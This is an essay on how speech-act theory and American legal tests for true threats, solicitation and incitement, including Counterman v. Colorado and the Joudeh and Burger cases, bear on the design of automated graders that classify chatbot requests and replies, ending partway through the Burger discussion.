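# Legal tests for threats, solicitation and incitement as models for automated judgment of speech

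## Speech acts, three legal tests and automated graders

A person may commit a crime with words alone by threatening to kill a neighbour, asking an acquaintance to do the killing, or urging a crowd to storm a building. American lawyers call these offences threats, solicitation and incitement. Courts have to work out what the speaker was doing with the words, and the words themselves are rarely enough to tell.

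AI companies now face a version of the same problem. Their chatbots receive requests that mention violence, some sincere and many fictional or flippant, and the companies sort them with automated *graders*. A grader is a program, usually a classifier or a language model with written instructions, that labels a user's request or a model's output. It has no witness testimony and often only a few lines of text to go on. Judges and legislatures have worked on the underlying distinctions for far longer, and philosophers of language have named those distinctions.

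### Words, act and effect

Suppose a tenant says to her landlord, "Raise the rent again and you'll be sorry." The same sentence could be a threat to set fire to his car, a warning that half the building is planning to move out, or a joke if the landlord is her brother and they are playing a board game.

In *How to do things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three things that a speaker does at once. The *locutionary act* is saying certain words with a certain meaning. The *illocutionary act* is what the speaker does in saying them, such as ordering, promising or warning. The *perlocutionary act* is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as persuading or frightening someone. In Austin's example, a man says "Shoot her!" to a companion. The locution is saying those two words, with "her" referring to a particular woman. The illocution is urging, advising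 or ordering the companion to shoot, and the perlocution is persuading the companion to do it. A *speech act* usually means something a person does by saying something, and the illocutionary act is the kind that matters most for criminal law.

An act and its effect can each occur without the other. The tenant can threaten a landlord who shrugs it off, or terrify him when she only meant to pass on news about the neighbours. Austin allowed one exception. He thought an illocutionary act needs *uptake*, meaning that the hearer has to hear the words and take them in the right sense. On this view, a threatening letter lost in the post is only an attempt to threaten.

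Austin excluded jokes from the scheme, treating joking, acting a part and writing poetry as non-serious uses of language. He held that a listener could be clear about the meaning and force of a sentence and still not know whether the speaker was serious. So anyone judging the tenant has to find out both what act her words would perform if she meant them and whether she meant them.

Austin thought that a judge who heard what was said should be able to decide which illocutionary act the speaker had performed, though not what effects it had. That is rather optimistic, and he conceded in a footnote that people can agree on the exact words and their meaning and still disagree about whether they were an order, a threat, advice or a warning. Later philosophers have mostly stressed the difficulty. Harris and McKinney write in *Speech-Act Theory* that one normally cannot tell what someone is doing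 from their words alone.

### When a threat succeeds as a threat

Speech acts can also go wrong in two ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry, following Austin, calls misfires and abuses. In a misfire, the speaker fails to perform the act. A bystander who announces a new name for an ocean liner has not named it, because he lacks the authority. In an abuse, the act takes place but falls short of a standard. Someone who promises to come to lunch without intending to come has still made a promise, though an insincere one.

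Austin's student John Searle turned this idea into lists of conditions. To make a promise, the speaker must be talking about his own future act, be able to do it, believe the hearer would welcome it, and intend to do it. His words must also count as placing him under an obligation. Changing one of these conditions changes the act. A Hong Kong Polytechnic University course page gives the example "I promise I will hit you", which has the grammar of a promise but is more like a threat because the hearer does not want to be hit.

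The linguist Tanya Karoli Christensen (2019), in *Indirect threats as an illegal speech act*, adapted the list to threats. The speaker refers to a future act. The hearer believes that the speaker can bring it about, and the speaker believes that the hearer does not want it. The speaker intends to do it, or at least intends the hearer to believe so. The utterance counts as an attempt to intimidate. A warning does not meet these conditions, because the person giving it neither controls the harm nor wants it. The tenant is warning if she is reporting that her neighbours will leave, but threatening if she is talking about her own matches and petrol. Her words are not a threat if she says them during a board game, because she is not trying to intimidate anybody.

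An empty threat is still a threat. Searle points out in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) that a speaker who promises or threatens expresses an intention whether or not he has it. American law treats threats the same way. A *true threat*, which the First Amendment does not protect, is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence, and the prosecution need not show that the speaker planned to carry it out.

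Most of these conditions concern what people believe and intend, which guilty speakers seldom state explicitly. Searle noticed that people can promise by saying "I hereby promise" but cannot threaten by saying "I hereby threaten". A search for the word "threaten" would therefore find many reports of threats but few actual threats. The law professors Lawrence Solan and Peter Tiersma, whose abstract appears in the BLS Library Blog's *The Language of Crime* (2012), observe that few criminals say "I hereby engage you to kill my spouse", and that many legal battles therefore concern how far a court may infer intent from language that is not criminal on its face.

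Linguists disagree about how hard threats are to identify. Bruce Fraser thought it virtually impossible to determine with certainty when someone has made one. Christensen replies that it is often straightforward, even when the wording is indirect. She searched a database of important Danish verdicts, found 196 cases involving threats, and analysed the 22 in which the threats were in writing. Most of these were indirect, and she could usually show which condition the writer was relying on. But prosecutors had already picked out these messages, and the court files often supplied the background, so explaining why they were threats was easier than finding threats among thousands of unsorted messages.

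### Speaker, hearer and crowd

Searle sorted illocutionary acts by their point, and his categories show how the three offences differ. A *commissive*, such as a promise, vow or threat, commits the speaker to a future course of action. A *directive*, such as an order, request or solicitation, is an attempt to get the hearer to do something. A court trying a threat looks at what the speaker said he would do or have others do, while a court trying a solicitation looks at what he wanted a particular hearer to do, usually to somebody else.

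Some linguists class threats as directives rather than commissives because so many have the form "do this or else". Christensen counters that only about a quarter of the threats in a set of 470 American examples stated a condition. A second study of 301 threats found a similar share, and a smaller study of 51 found 37%. The philosopher Henry Ian Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, holds that every threat has an underlying conditional structure, whether or not the condition is spoken. On this view, a torturer who tells a victim what is about to happen is making an announcement rather than a threat, since nothing the victim does can prevent it. The dispute matters less in court, where "I will kill you" can be a true threat with or without an "unless".

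Incitement is harder to classify. It resembles a directive issued to many people, because the speaker wants an audience, often of strangers, to act against some third party. Yet "inciting" also suggests a result, as "persuading" does, which would make it a perlocutionary act. Kurzon (1998), in *The speech act status of incitement*, started from that assumption and concluded that whether an utterance is incitement depends on how it is interpreted in the situation, whether or not the hearers play any part. Weston (2024), in *Genocidal Speech and Speech Act Theory*, objects that lawyers dealing with incitement to genocide have relied too heavily on classifying it as illocutionary. Under the American test, as Calvert (2025) describes it in *Online Hate Speech, Threats, and Incitement*, advocacy loses protection only when it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is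 likely to succeed, so a court must estimate how likely an effect was, even if it never happened.

Police in London have claimed that drill, a style of rap, incites violence. Jalloh (2025), in *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Raps*, argues that anyone who makes this claim must show that the artist was inciting violence and not performing some other speech act, and that this will often be very difficult.

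### Why some utterances count as acts

The law professor Kent Greenawalt (1989) gave an influential account of why a state committed to free speech may punish such speech. In *Speech, Crime, and the Uses of Language*, which draws on Austin, he argued that the usual reasons for free speech cover utterances that assert facts or values, because these help people find the truth, expose abuses of power or give vent to feeling. Other utterances are "situation-altering". "I bid three hearts" changes the state of a card game, "Let's mug that guy and divide whatever we find in his wallet" creates a plan, and "Your money or your life" forces a new choice on the victim. Greenawalt held that the reasons for free speech apply to such utterances weakly or not at all. Where an utterance both expresses something and alters the situation, he would weigh the value of the expression against the harm.

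The distinction is appealing but does not hold in every case. In a review of the book, Schwarzschild (1990) pointed out that "Your wife has a lover" is a plain assertion that can drastically alter a situation. He also complained that Greenawalt seldom explained how he did the weighing. For example, Greenawalt would punish a speaker who urges a crime and wants it done promptly, but exempt one who sincerely recommends the same crime to a person seeking advice. Schwarzschild could not see why the value of advice outweighs the danger in the second case.

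Weston (2022) goes further in *When Does Speech Perform Regulable Action?*, noting that Austin himself gave up the distinction between utterances that do things and utterances that merely state things, because stating is also an act. Since all speech is action, Weston argues, one has to ask what kind of act an utterance is and whether there is good reason to forbid it. The law professor Eugene Volokh (2004) reaches a similar conclusion from constitutional law in *Speech as Conduct*. In his view, threats and perjury are punishable because they fall within exceptions to free speech protection, "not because they are somehow not speech". Weston and Volokh seem to have the stronger argument. Greenawalt's examples remain useful as descriptions of particular acts, but asking whether an utterance is an act or an opinion is too coarse a test for a court, and would be for a grader too.

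### The three offences side by side

In US law, the mental element for threats comes from the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Counterman v. Colorado*. The elements of solicitation come from the federal statute on crimes of violence, as stated in the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Solicitation to Commit a Crime of Violence*, though state laws vary.

| | True threat | Solicitation | Incitement |
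|---|---|---|---|
| **Addressee** | Usually the target, a particular person or group | Another person, whom the speaker wants to commit the crime | An audience, whom the speaker wants to act |
| **Content** | A serious expression that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence | A request, command or other attempt to persuade someone to commit a particular crime | Advocacy of imminent lawless action |
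| **Mental element** | At least recklessness: consciously disregarding a substantial risk that others will take the words as threatening violence | Intent that the other person commit the crime | Intent that lawless action follow at once |
| **Context** | Whatever bears on how a reasonable person would understand the words | Circumstances that strongly support the intent | Circumstances that make imminent lawless action likely |
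| **Must harm follow?** | No | No | No, but it must be likely |

Much of the judgment depends on the context row. For solicitation, the Justice Department's *Strongly Corroborative Circumstances* page lists the circumstances Congress had in mind: the speaker offered payment, threatened the other person in case they refused, asked repeatedly, or insisted that he was serious. These are outward signs of Searle's sincerity condition, which nobody can observe directly. The person asked need not be willing or even able to commit the crime. According to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 373*, it is no defence that this person was incompetent or immune from prosecution.

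Other countries define criminal threats differently. Christensen compares the Danish penal code with the British statute on threats to kill. Under the Danish code, a threat must be fit to provoke serious fear. Under the British statute, the speaker must intend the other person to fear that the speaker will carry out the threat. Neither law requires proof that the victim was afraid.

In an American criminal trial, the judge rules on questions of law, such as whether the First Amendment bars the charge, and the jury, if there is one, decides what the defendant did and intended. The prosecution must prove each element beyond a reasonable doubt. Defendants sometimes have to prove a defense, such as having renounced a solicitation, but only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. Expert witnesses, including linguists, may explain how people use a phrase, but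 the federal rules of evidence bar them from telling a criminal jury whether the defendant had the required state of mind. The verdict is itself a speech act. Searle observed that a judge who pronounces someone guilty makes a factual claim, which may be wrong, and also makes that person guilty for legal purposes. Institutions need such acts to bring disputes to an end.

### The parts of a grader

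A grader's label can likewise be both a claim about a text and an act. If a company's software relies on the label, it blocks the user's message even if the claim is false.

Four parts produce that outcome. The *input* is the text the grader receives, which may be one message, a whole conversation or an account's history. The *policy text* is the written rule the grader is told to apply. A classifier trained on examples may have no such text at run time, and its rule is then implicit in the labels people gave those examples. The *label* is the output. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on language models and harmful content, defines text classification as assigning predefined labels to a text, so a grader can only choose among the categories its designers thought of. The *threshold* is the level of suspicion at which the grader flags a text.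 Many classifiers give a score, say between 0 and 1, and the company picks the score above which the software acts. If a language model returns only a verdict, wording such as "flag only clear cases" serves as a less precise threshold.

A grader's input limits what it can judge. If it receives only "Raise the rent again and you'll be sorry", even the most careful policy text cannot show that the words were spoken during a board game. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed dealt with slurs, stereotypes, profanity and similar features, which are simpler to label and do not appear in the tenant's sentence.

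### Three things to grade

A single exchange with a chatbot can contain several speech acts by different parties, which further complicates grading. Suppose the tenant types, "Write a letter telling my landlord he'll be sorry." A company might want to grade any of three things.

One speech act is her request, a directive whose hearer is the model. The landlord has heard nothing, and she may want a stiff complaint that mentions the housing court, a scene for a play, or something to frighten him with. A grader that examines the request judges what she seems to want.

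The model's reply is separate from the user's request. The model might refuse, suggest a calmer letter, or write a page of threats. An innocent request can get a bad reply, as when a user asks for firmness and the model adds a reference to the landlord's children. The model can also respond well to a malicious request. A grader that looks at the reply is judging the model's behavior, so its label is weak evidence of the user's intentions.

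The letter can also be judged as a message to a third person, the landlord. If the tenant signs it and sends it, it may be a true threat, and she is the one who made it. Until then there has been no uptake. A grader at this point has to imagine how the landlord would understand the letter, which depends on facts that may not appear in the chat, such as an earlier quarrel or a window broken last month. The grader usually cannot find out whether she sent it. A policy that merely prohibits "threats" doesn't specify which of these objects the grader should examine, so two graders could apply it faithfully and return opposite labels.

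### Counting mistakes

A *false positive* is a harmless text that the grader flags, such as the joke over the board game. A *false negative* is a harmful text that it passes, such as the arson threat that never mentions fire. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category the grader is meant to detect. *Recall* is the share of texts in that category that it flags. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but reduces recall, and lowering it does the reverse. In these terms, proof beyond a reasonable doubt is a very high threshold, which lets some guilty people go free so that fewer innocent ones are convicted.

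Zhang and colleagues supply a harmless example from their own method. They used a language model, GPT-4-turbo, to judge the relevance of 3,087 research papers from their titles and abstracts. They set the criterion for high recall, accepting that some irrelevant papers would get through. The model kept 751 papers. Four of the researchers then read those in full and rejected just over half under their eligibility criteria, so the model's precision in predicting the final selection was modest, but the human reading made up for it. Its recall is harder to know because the checks covered the papers it had kept, and any relevant paper among the 2,336 it discarded would have been missed. Likewise, people who review only flagged messages cannot tell which messages should have been flagged but weren't.

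The *base rate* is the share of examined texts that are what the grader is meant to detect. Real threats are probably a tiny fraction of what people type to chatbots, and when the base rate is that low, even a grader that seldom errs on harmless messages can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Precision measured on a test set that is half threats can therefore be much higher than precision on live traffic.

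All of these measures also need a correct answer to compare the label with. Human raters may mostly agree on how to label a slur, but one may read "you'll be sorry" as a threat and another as a warning. The measured error rate then depends partly on whose reading the test's designers chose as correct.

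## Counterman v. Colorado: when a message is a true threat

American courts have argued for more than half a century over whether to judge an alleged threat by the speaker's understanding of it, the target's, or that of a reasonable outsider who knows the circumstances. The Supreme Court settled part of the argument in June 2023 in Counterman v. Colorado. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician he had never met. Prosecutors must now prove both that a reasonable person would have taken the words as a threat of violence and that the speaker was at least reckless about how others would take them. Most of this test came from three earlier decisions.

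### From a protest to a Facebook page

In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a young opponent of the Vietnam War had told a small crowd that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, "the first man I want to get in my sights" was President Lyndon Johnson. He was convicted of threatening the president, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. *Assessing Online True Threats and Their Impacts* (Kovacs-Goodman and Schoenauer Sebag, 2023) recounts his lawyer's emphasis that Watts was speaking in a political debate, that his statement was conditional on joining an army he had vowed never to join, and that both he and the crowd laughed. The Court concluded that the statement was political hyperbole. Only the condition appears in his words, so someone reading a transcript wouldn't know about the laughter and might have to guess at the setting.

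In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the majority described true threats as statements in which "the speaker means to communicate a serious expression of an intent" to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The case concerned a Virginia law against burning a cross in order to intimidate someone. It covered two incidents, a cross burned at a Ku Klux Klan rally and another that two men set fire to in a Black neighbour's yard. Under the Court's definition, Virginia could ban cross burning that was meant to intimidate. But the law also treated any cross burning as evidence of that intent. Four justices objected that this clause ignored the circumstances, such as whether the cross stood on a neighbour's lawn or at a gathering of like-minded people, and whether the landowner had agreed to it. The clause worked rather like a keyword filter, which flags a word regardless of context.

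The phrase "means to communicate" in the definition was ambiguous. It could require that the speaker intend to threaten, or only that he intend to say what he said. According to Kovacs-Goodman and Schoenauer Sebag, three federal appeals courts adopted the first reading, while the others still asked only how a reasonable person would understand the words.

In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Court considered violent lyrics that Anthony Elonis had posted about his wife on Facebook after she left him. He posted under a rapper's name and included disclaimers that the lyrics were fictitious, but one post said, "I'm not going to rest until your body is a mess". The Court held that the federal threats statute requires more than negligence, so a jury could not convict Elonis merely because a reasonable person would have seen a threat. The justices left open whether recklessness would be enough,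 and they interpreted only the statute, not the First Amendment. Still, they separated two questions that *Black* had combined: whether a statement is a threat, which depends on what it conveys to the person receiving it, and whether the speaker is guilty, which also depends on his state of mind.

### Two years of unanswered messages

From 2014 to 2016, Counterman wrote to Coles Whalen, a singer in Colorado. She never replied and repeatedly blocked him, but each time he opened a new account and carried on. As the Supreme Court describes them, many of the messages were banal, such as "Good morning sweetheart". Others suggested that he was watching her. He asked whether he had seen her in a white Jeep and mentioned "a couple [of] physical sightings". Some were hostile, including "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you" and "You're not being good for human relations. Die."

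Whalen believed her life was in danger. She slept badly, stopped walking alone, and cancelled performances even though she could hardly afford to. When she finally went to the authorities, the only evidence that Counterman had followed her was his own claims, so the prosecution relied on the messages.

Colorado charged Counterman under a stalking statute, which covers repeated communication that causes the recipient serious emotional distress and would cause a reasonable person the same. He asked the judge to dismiss the charge, arguing that his messages were not true threats. The judge applied Colorado's objective test, considered all the circumstances, and ruled that they were. A jury then convicted him. The prosecution never had to prove that he realised how the messages might strike her. He was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, according to a brief to the Supreme Court from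 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

This was an awkward case for deciding what a threat is. *The First Amendment Problem of Stalking* points out that prosecutors had dropped a separate threats charge before the trial, so the jury never had to find that Counterman had threatened anyone. Kovacs-Goodman and Schoenauer Sebag report that some justices seemed confused about this. At oral argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch wondered why Colorado had not prosecuted Counterman for stalking, when in fact it had.

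### Why the speaker's awareness matters

Justice Elena Kagan wrote the Supreme Court's opinion for five justices. She accepted that words can be a threat whatever the speaker was thinking, because they cause fear once the recipient understands them as a threat. She still asked about the speaker's state of mind because of the *chilling effect*, in which a law against one kind of speech also deters people from lawful speech close to it. A speaker may be unsure whether his words are lawful, fear that a court will get it wrong, or dread the legal bills. Requiring proof of a guilty mind leaves a margin of safety around lawful speech.

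Kagan acknowledged that some people who make real threats will go free because nobody can prove what they were thinking. In grading terms, the Court accepted more false negatives to get fewer false positives, largely to protect people who would never come before a judge but might otherwise censor themselves for fear of prosecution.

Criminal lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are, and Kagan applied this ranking to threats. A speaker acts with *purpose* if he wants others to receive his words as a threat, and with *knowledge* if he is practically certain that they will. He is *reckless* if he is aware that others could regard the words as threatening violence and "delivers them anyway". He is *negligent* if he does not notice that risk but should have. The Court ruled out negligence as the standard because it is equivalent to the objective test.

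Kagan gave several reasons for stopping at recklessness. Higher standards, such as knowledge or purpose, are harder to prove because there is seldom direct evidence of what someone was thinking, and each step up probably adds less protection for lawful speech. A person who knowingly risks terrifying somebody has done more than make a mistake. The Court had also used recklessness since 1964 in defamation suits by public figures. Incitement requires intent, but Kagan attributed this to its closeness to political protest and to the Court's failure in the early twentieth century to protect people who merely advocated lawbreaking.

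### The other four justices

Smolla (2023) sees "deep rifts" over free speech law among the four opinions in the case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, whom Gorsuch joined in large part, agreed that the prosecution had to prove something about Counterman's state of mind. She thought recklessness was enough in his case because he had kept contacting a woman who kept blocking him. But for an isolated statement, she argued, prosecutors should have to prove that the speaker wanted to threaten or was substantially certain that others would take his words as a threat.

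Sotomayor's argument rests on how easily people misread a single remark. Online readers often can't hear the speaker's tone or see their expression, and may not know who is speaking. Forums have different norms, and posts reach people the writer never meant to address. She worried about a teenager who sends a classmate violent song lyrics, and about religious and cultural minorities whose ways of talking are misunderstood by outsiders.

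Her best example was Charles Evers, a civil rights leader who organised a boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi. He warned people that if they broke the boycott, "we're gonna break your damn neck". In 1982 the Court held that the First Amendment protected his speeches, since nothing apart from the speeches showed that he had authorised or directly threatened violence. Evers must have known that listeners might feel threatened, so Sotomayor argued that he would have lost under a recklessness standard. His case and *Watts* make Kagan's claim that threats are further from politics than incitement look rather weak.

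Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have kept the objective test. She argued that a threat causes the same harm whether or not the speaker understands that it is threatening, and that the test already protected innocent speakers. A true threat must express an intent to commit unlawful violence against particular people, which excludes merely offensive speech. The reasonable listener must also know the whole context, including the speaker's tone, the audience and the medium. Although most of the appeals courts and state high courts that had considered objective statutes had upheld them, Counterman's lawyer struggled to name past prosecutions that had come close to punishing protected speech.

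Barrett called the choice of standard a "Goldilocks judgment", and Kagan replied in a footnote that there are worse things than being "just right". In Barrett's view, the new rule would help a deluded speaker who did not realise he was frightening, a devious one who denied realising it, and a lucky one who left no evidence either way. She thought it would also apply outside criminal trials because the ruling concerned the First Amendment, so victims seeking restraining orders and schools disciplining students might have to prove recklessness too.

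Barrett is right that the objective test separates most threats from jokes. The Court decided *Watts* without ruling on what Watts intended. But Barrett assumes that jurors can reconstruct a context they may never have encountered. Popehat's blog post *Supreme Court Clarifies "True Threats" First Amendment Exception*, written on the day of the ruling, gives the example of a youth who talks trash on a gaming forum, where a middle-aged Canadian mother reads it. It is unclear whether he has to consider how she would take the post or only how other players would. On this view, requiring recklessness does not solve the problem, because the risk that a speaker disregards still depends on which audience the court has in mind.

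### What courts did with the ruling

*Fear and Free Speech (2025)* faults the Court for failing to acknowledge the harm to free speech when the law does not protect the targets of threats and stalking. That is a fair criticism of the majority, although Sotomayor did observe that threats can frighten people into silence. *The Mens Rea of True Threats* proposes a division close to hers, which would not apply the subjective standard to repeated speech and would require knowledge for isolated remarks.

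Birnholtz and Kugler (2026), in *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech*, carried out the first empirical study of the effects of *Counterman*. They examined how the decision had affected jury instructions, convictions, stalking and harassment statutes, and protective orders, looking at federal and state courts separately.

In the federal courts, they found minimal change in jury instructions and no convictions overturned because of *Counterman*. Judges had even cited the decision as a reason to admit damaging evidence about a defendant's intent. When prosecutors must prove what a defendant knew, they have a reason to show the jury how he behaved, so a rule designed to protect speakers can put more of their conduct before the court.

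The effects in state courts were larger but still modest. Some courts vacated convictions because the judge had not properly instructed the jury on the mental element, but none struck down a stalking or harassment statute. A minority of states applied the recklessness standard in civil cases, but most left protective orders alone. Birnholtz and Kugler consider the position precarious. Many courts have assumed that the ruling reaches only criminal cases and that numerous stalking and harassment laws fall outside the law of true threats. Both assumptions are debatable, and courts have begun to disagree about them.

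Barrett's fears about restraining orders have mostly not come true so far. The findings are less informative about the chilling effect, because a person who decides not to post leaves no court record.

### A wish about "someone"

In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida indicted Neda Joudeh over an online comment that included the sentence "I wish someone would in alive him." *Federal Judge Dismissed Indictment based on social media post (2026)*, a notice for federal defence lawyers, reports that her lawyer asked the judge to consider the comment in its political and grammatical context. Judge Carlos Mendoza dismissed the indictment on 1 August 2026.

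Judge Mendoza of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had little more than one sentence to work with when ruling in *United States of America v. Neda Joudeh* (2026). Prosecutors had not explained in the indictment where or why Joudeh posted the comment, whom she was addressing, or who "him" was. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss an indictment looks only at the indictment and assumes that the facts alleged in it are true. Juries normally decide whether words amount to a true threat, so Mendoza could dismiss the case only if no reasonable jury could find one.

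Under the standard jury instruction for this federal offence in Florida, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to communicate a true threat or knew that others would see the message as one. This is stricter than the mental element in *Counterman*, which set only a constitutional minimum, and may partly explain why *Counterman* changed so little in federal courts. Mendoza did not need to consider what Joudeh intended, because he found no threat in her words.

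He began by granting the prosecutors' argument that "in alive" was a typing error for "unalive", a euphemism for kill. The difficulty was that even on this reading, Joudeh had only expressed a wish. The prosecution of James Comey over "86 47", by contrast, depended on the meaning of a phrase.

Mendoza accepted that a wish can be a true threat in the right context. But where courts had treated a wish as a threat, the speaker had said other things too. In *United States v. Stock*, a man wrote on Craigslist that he wished a police officer would die. In the same post he described spending three hours looking for the officer, intending to drag his car to a waterfall and drown him. In *United States v. Christenson*, a man wrote in an email that he hoped someone would kill President Obama and his family. In another email from the same period, he wrote that he would kill Obama himself if he could.

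The prosecutors also argued that Joudeh's comment was a conditional threat. Mendoza replied that it contained no condition. He contrasted it with a case in which a man left voicemails promising graphic violence against a lawyer and his firm if the lawyer did not return a fee. In that case, the victim could tell from the words what would happen and what would trigger it.

Mendoza also compared the comment with statements in two other cases. In *United States v. Giancola*, another Florida judge had let a charge proceed over a post reading "I would shoot them dead. Gestapo Lives Don't Matter." Mendoza considered that statement specific and violent. In *United States v. O'Dwyer*, an appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a charge against a man who asked "suppose I become 'homicidal'?" and added that a number of scoundrels might then be at risk. Mendoza thought even this was more threatening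 than what Joudeh had written.

These cases are not entirely consistent. "I would shoot them dead" is also hypothetical, and "them" is hardly more specific than "him". One difference is that the speaker in *Giancola* was talking about what he himself would do, which is Christensen's first condition for a threat. Joudeh left the act to an unspecified "someone", so her sentence is closer to a directive than a commissive, if it was anything more than venting. But O'Dwyer was talking about himself too, and he escaped trial. Judges seem to weigh who would act, how definite the violence is and how remote the hypothesis is, without a formula for combining these factors.

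Mendoza decided only that the prosecutors had failed to describe a threat, not that the comment was harmless where Joudeh posted it. The prosecutors had to supply the context, and the defendant benefited when they did not. A grader has no rule that missing context favors the speaker unless someone writes one into the policy text.

### What a single message leaves out

A program that reads text can do a fair amount of Mendoza's analysis. It can check whether the words refer to violence, whether the speaker would be the one to commit it, and whether there is an identifiable target. Those checks are enough to distinguish Joudeh's wish from an explicit promise to kill.

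They are not enough to apply the objective test in full, because the reasonable person in that test knows the circumstances. Colorado gives its juries five factors to consider, which Barrett cited as a good example of how to take context into account. Applied to Counterman's messages, they depend heavily on facts outside the wording:

| Colorado's factor | In Counterman's case | Available from one message? |
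|---|---|---|
| **Role in a broader exchange** | Hundreds of messages over two years, with no reply | No |
| **Medium and its conventions** | Facebook messages | Partly, if the grader's designers specify the platform |
| **Manner of delivery** | Direct contact through a series of new accounts | Only if the grader also receives account data |
| **Relationship** | Strangers who had never met | Rarely, unless the writer mentions it |
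| **Recipient's reaction** | Fear, blocking, cancelled performances | No |

At oral argument, Chief Justice John Roberts read out one of Counterman's messages, "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you," and joked that he could not promise he had never said it. A parent might say it to a child who will not put down a phone. It became frightening because Counterman was a stranger to the woman he sent it to, she had blocked him, and he had already told her that he had seen her in person.

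The speaker's awareness is even harder to determine from text, and courts usually infer it from conduct. Counterman's new accounts are good evidence, since he presumably knew that Whalen did not want to hear from him if he had to open another account to write to her. But recklessness requires him to be aware that she might see the messages as threatening violence, and a deluded man could attribute the blocking to shyness or a technical fault. Whalen never replied, and a victim should not have to, but a reply saying that he was frightening her and must stop would have made the proof stronger.

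A grader that receives one message has neither kind of evidence, so its designers should not ask it whether the sender was reckless. They could reasonably ask it whether the wording expresses an intention to commit violence and leave the sender's state of mind to a reviewer who can see the history.

Even then, a grader working message by message would miss much of what Counterman did. It would be right to pass "Good morning sweetheart", which is not a threat on any reading. But the message was still part of the stalking, because it came from a stranger who would not stop writing. Sotomayor made a similar point about people who call persistently and hang up without speaking, where the content may not matter at all. A platform could detect persistent unwanted contact by counting blocks and replacement accounts, without grading the messages.

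## United States v. Burger: threats in games, songs and stories

In January 2025 James Burger was an 18-year-old high school senior in Round Rock, Texas, who used Roblox, an online platform where people build games and virtual places and explore them as cartoon avatars. In a virtual church there, he talked about guns, martyrdom and an attack on Christians. A federal grand jury charged him with three counts of transmitting threats. His messages looked alarming, but his lawyers argued that they were harmless given where he had typed them. In Billy Counterman's case, by contrast, many of the messages looked harmless to anyone who did not know the history behind them.

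A criminal court can't set play-acting aside as a non-serious use of language, as Austin did, because it may have to decide whether the speaker was acting.

### Three conversations in "Church"

The virtual church, called "Church", had no tasks or goals, and players stood among the pews and argued. In *United States of America v. James Wesley Burger* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit describes avatars of skinheads, Irish Republican Army members in balaclavas, SS officers who denied the Holocaust, and people in Middle Eastern clothing who discussed violent jihad. The judges thought it unclear whether the typical player sincerely held the views he expressed there.

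On 21 January, Burger said through his avatar that he had guns in case the authorities wanted to arrest him. Another player asked what he would do if they tried. He answered that he was ready to sacrifice his life, would detonate munitions he had prepared, and would use his firearms "to take many with me". A player in Pennsylvania took screenshots and sent them to the FBI.

Two days later Burger came back with a different avatar and name. He told a player in Nevada that he wanted martyrdom at a Christian concert. When another player asked how long it would be, he said months, probably April, and that it would "deal a grievous wound upon the followers of the Cross". That player promised to pray for him and told a third player that his brother was about to carry out his attack. Burger would not confirm anything aloud, but said "things are in motion". The Nevada player, who was also a high school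 senior, reported him too.

Evidence of the third conversation came from a keylogger, not a player's report. Burger's uncle had installed the program, which records whatever someone types, on the computer Burger used. It recorded him typing into Roblox that "it" would happen at a music festival on "the 12 of Shawwal", a date in the Islamic calendar. Prosecutors took this to mean 12 April 2025, when a Christian concert was scheduled in Austin. The keylogger captured only Burger's side, so it did not show who else was present, what they had said to him or how they reacted.

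### The argument about avatars

Burger's public defenders asked the judge to dismiss the charges before trial. In their motion, quoted by Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch, they argued that a character had been portraying a fundamentalist in a game about arguing over religion, and that "provocation and trolling were part of the game". On this view, Burger was playing a role, like an actor who plays a murderer, and was not threatening anyone.

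In the *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2025), prosecutors replied that the law has no "avatar" exception. They said that Burger and his friends were using Roblox to talk, much as they might have used a telephone, rather than to play, and that the cartoon figures helped hide who they were. According to the prosecutors, Burger had begun the third conversation on Discord, a chat service, and moved it to Roblox for secrecy. They also stressed that the two players who called the FBI knew these forums well and could tell a real threat from role-play or trolling (provoking people for fun).

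Much of the prosecution's other evidence came from outside the game. Burger had searched for "Lone wolf terrorists isis" and "Festivals happening near me". The *Government's Post-Hearing Supplement in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2025) adds that he visited the website of the company selling tickets for the April concert, both before and after he named the date. He had written on Discord about rifle training and saving up for a suppressor. His uncle had been worried enough to move his own guns out of the house.

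The two sides also disagreed about whether a judge or a jury should decide if words are a true threat. Burger's *Post-Hearing Supplement to Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that this is a question of law, which a judge can answer without the "fear or emotion" that might cloud a jury's judgment. It relied partly on the case of Jake Baker, a Michigan student who wrote violent sexual stories and exchanged emails about similar fantasies with a man he had met online. A judge dismissed the charges in 1995, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1997 because neither man had sent the emails to intimidate anyone.

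Baker's case shows a problem with the charge based on the conversation the keylogger recorded. If the prosecutors were right about that conversation, Burger was confiding in a sympathiser, who was presumably pleased to hear about the plan. One of Christensen's conditions for a threat is that the hearer does not want the act to happen. The prosecutors cited an earlier ruling that the intended victims need not know of a threat, but that ruling does not settle whether telling a friend about a plan is a threat or only evidence of a plan.

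### What the hearers knew

Judge Alan Albright dismissed the indictment in November 2025 and gave his reasons in December. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quotes them at length in *Were Statements in Roblox Chats …*. Albright found that Burger had been speaking as a character, among other people playing characters, "in a fictional game understood as such by all participants". The statements were also unspecific, and he concluded that no reasonable juror could find any of them a true threat.

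He refused to consider the searches and the other outside evidence. In his view, a communication is a threat if the people who receive it would reasonably fear that the speaker will act on it. "Logic dictates", he wrote, that only facts known to those people can count, and nobody in Church had seen Burger's search history.

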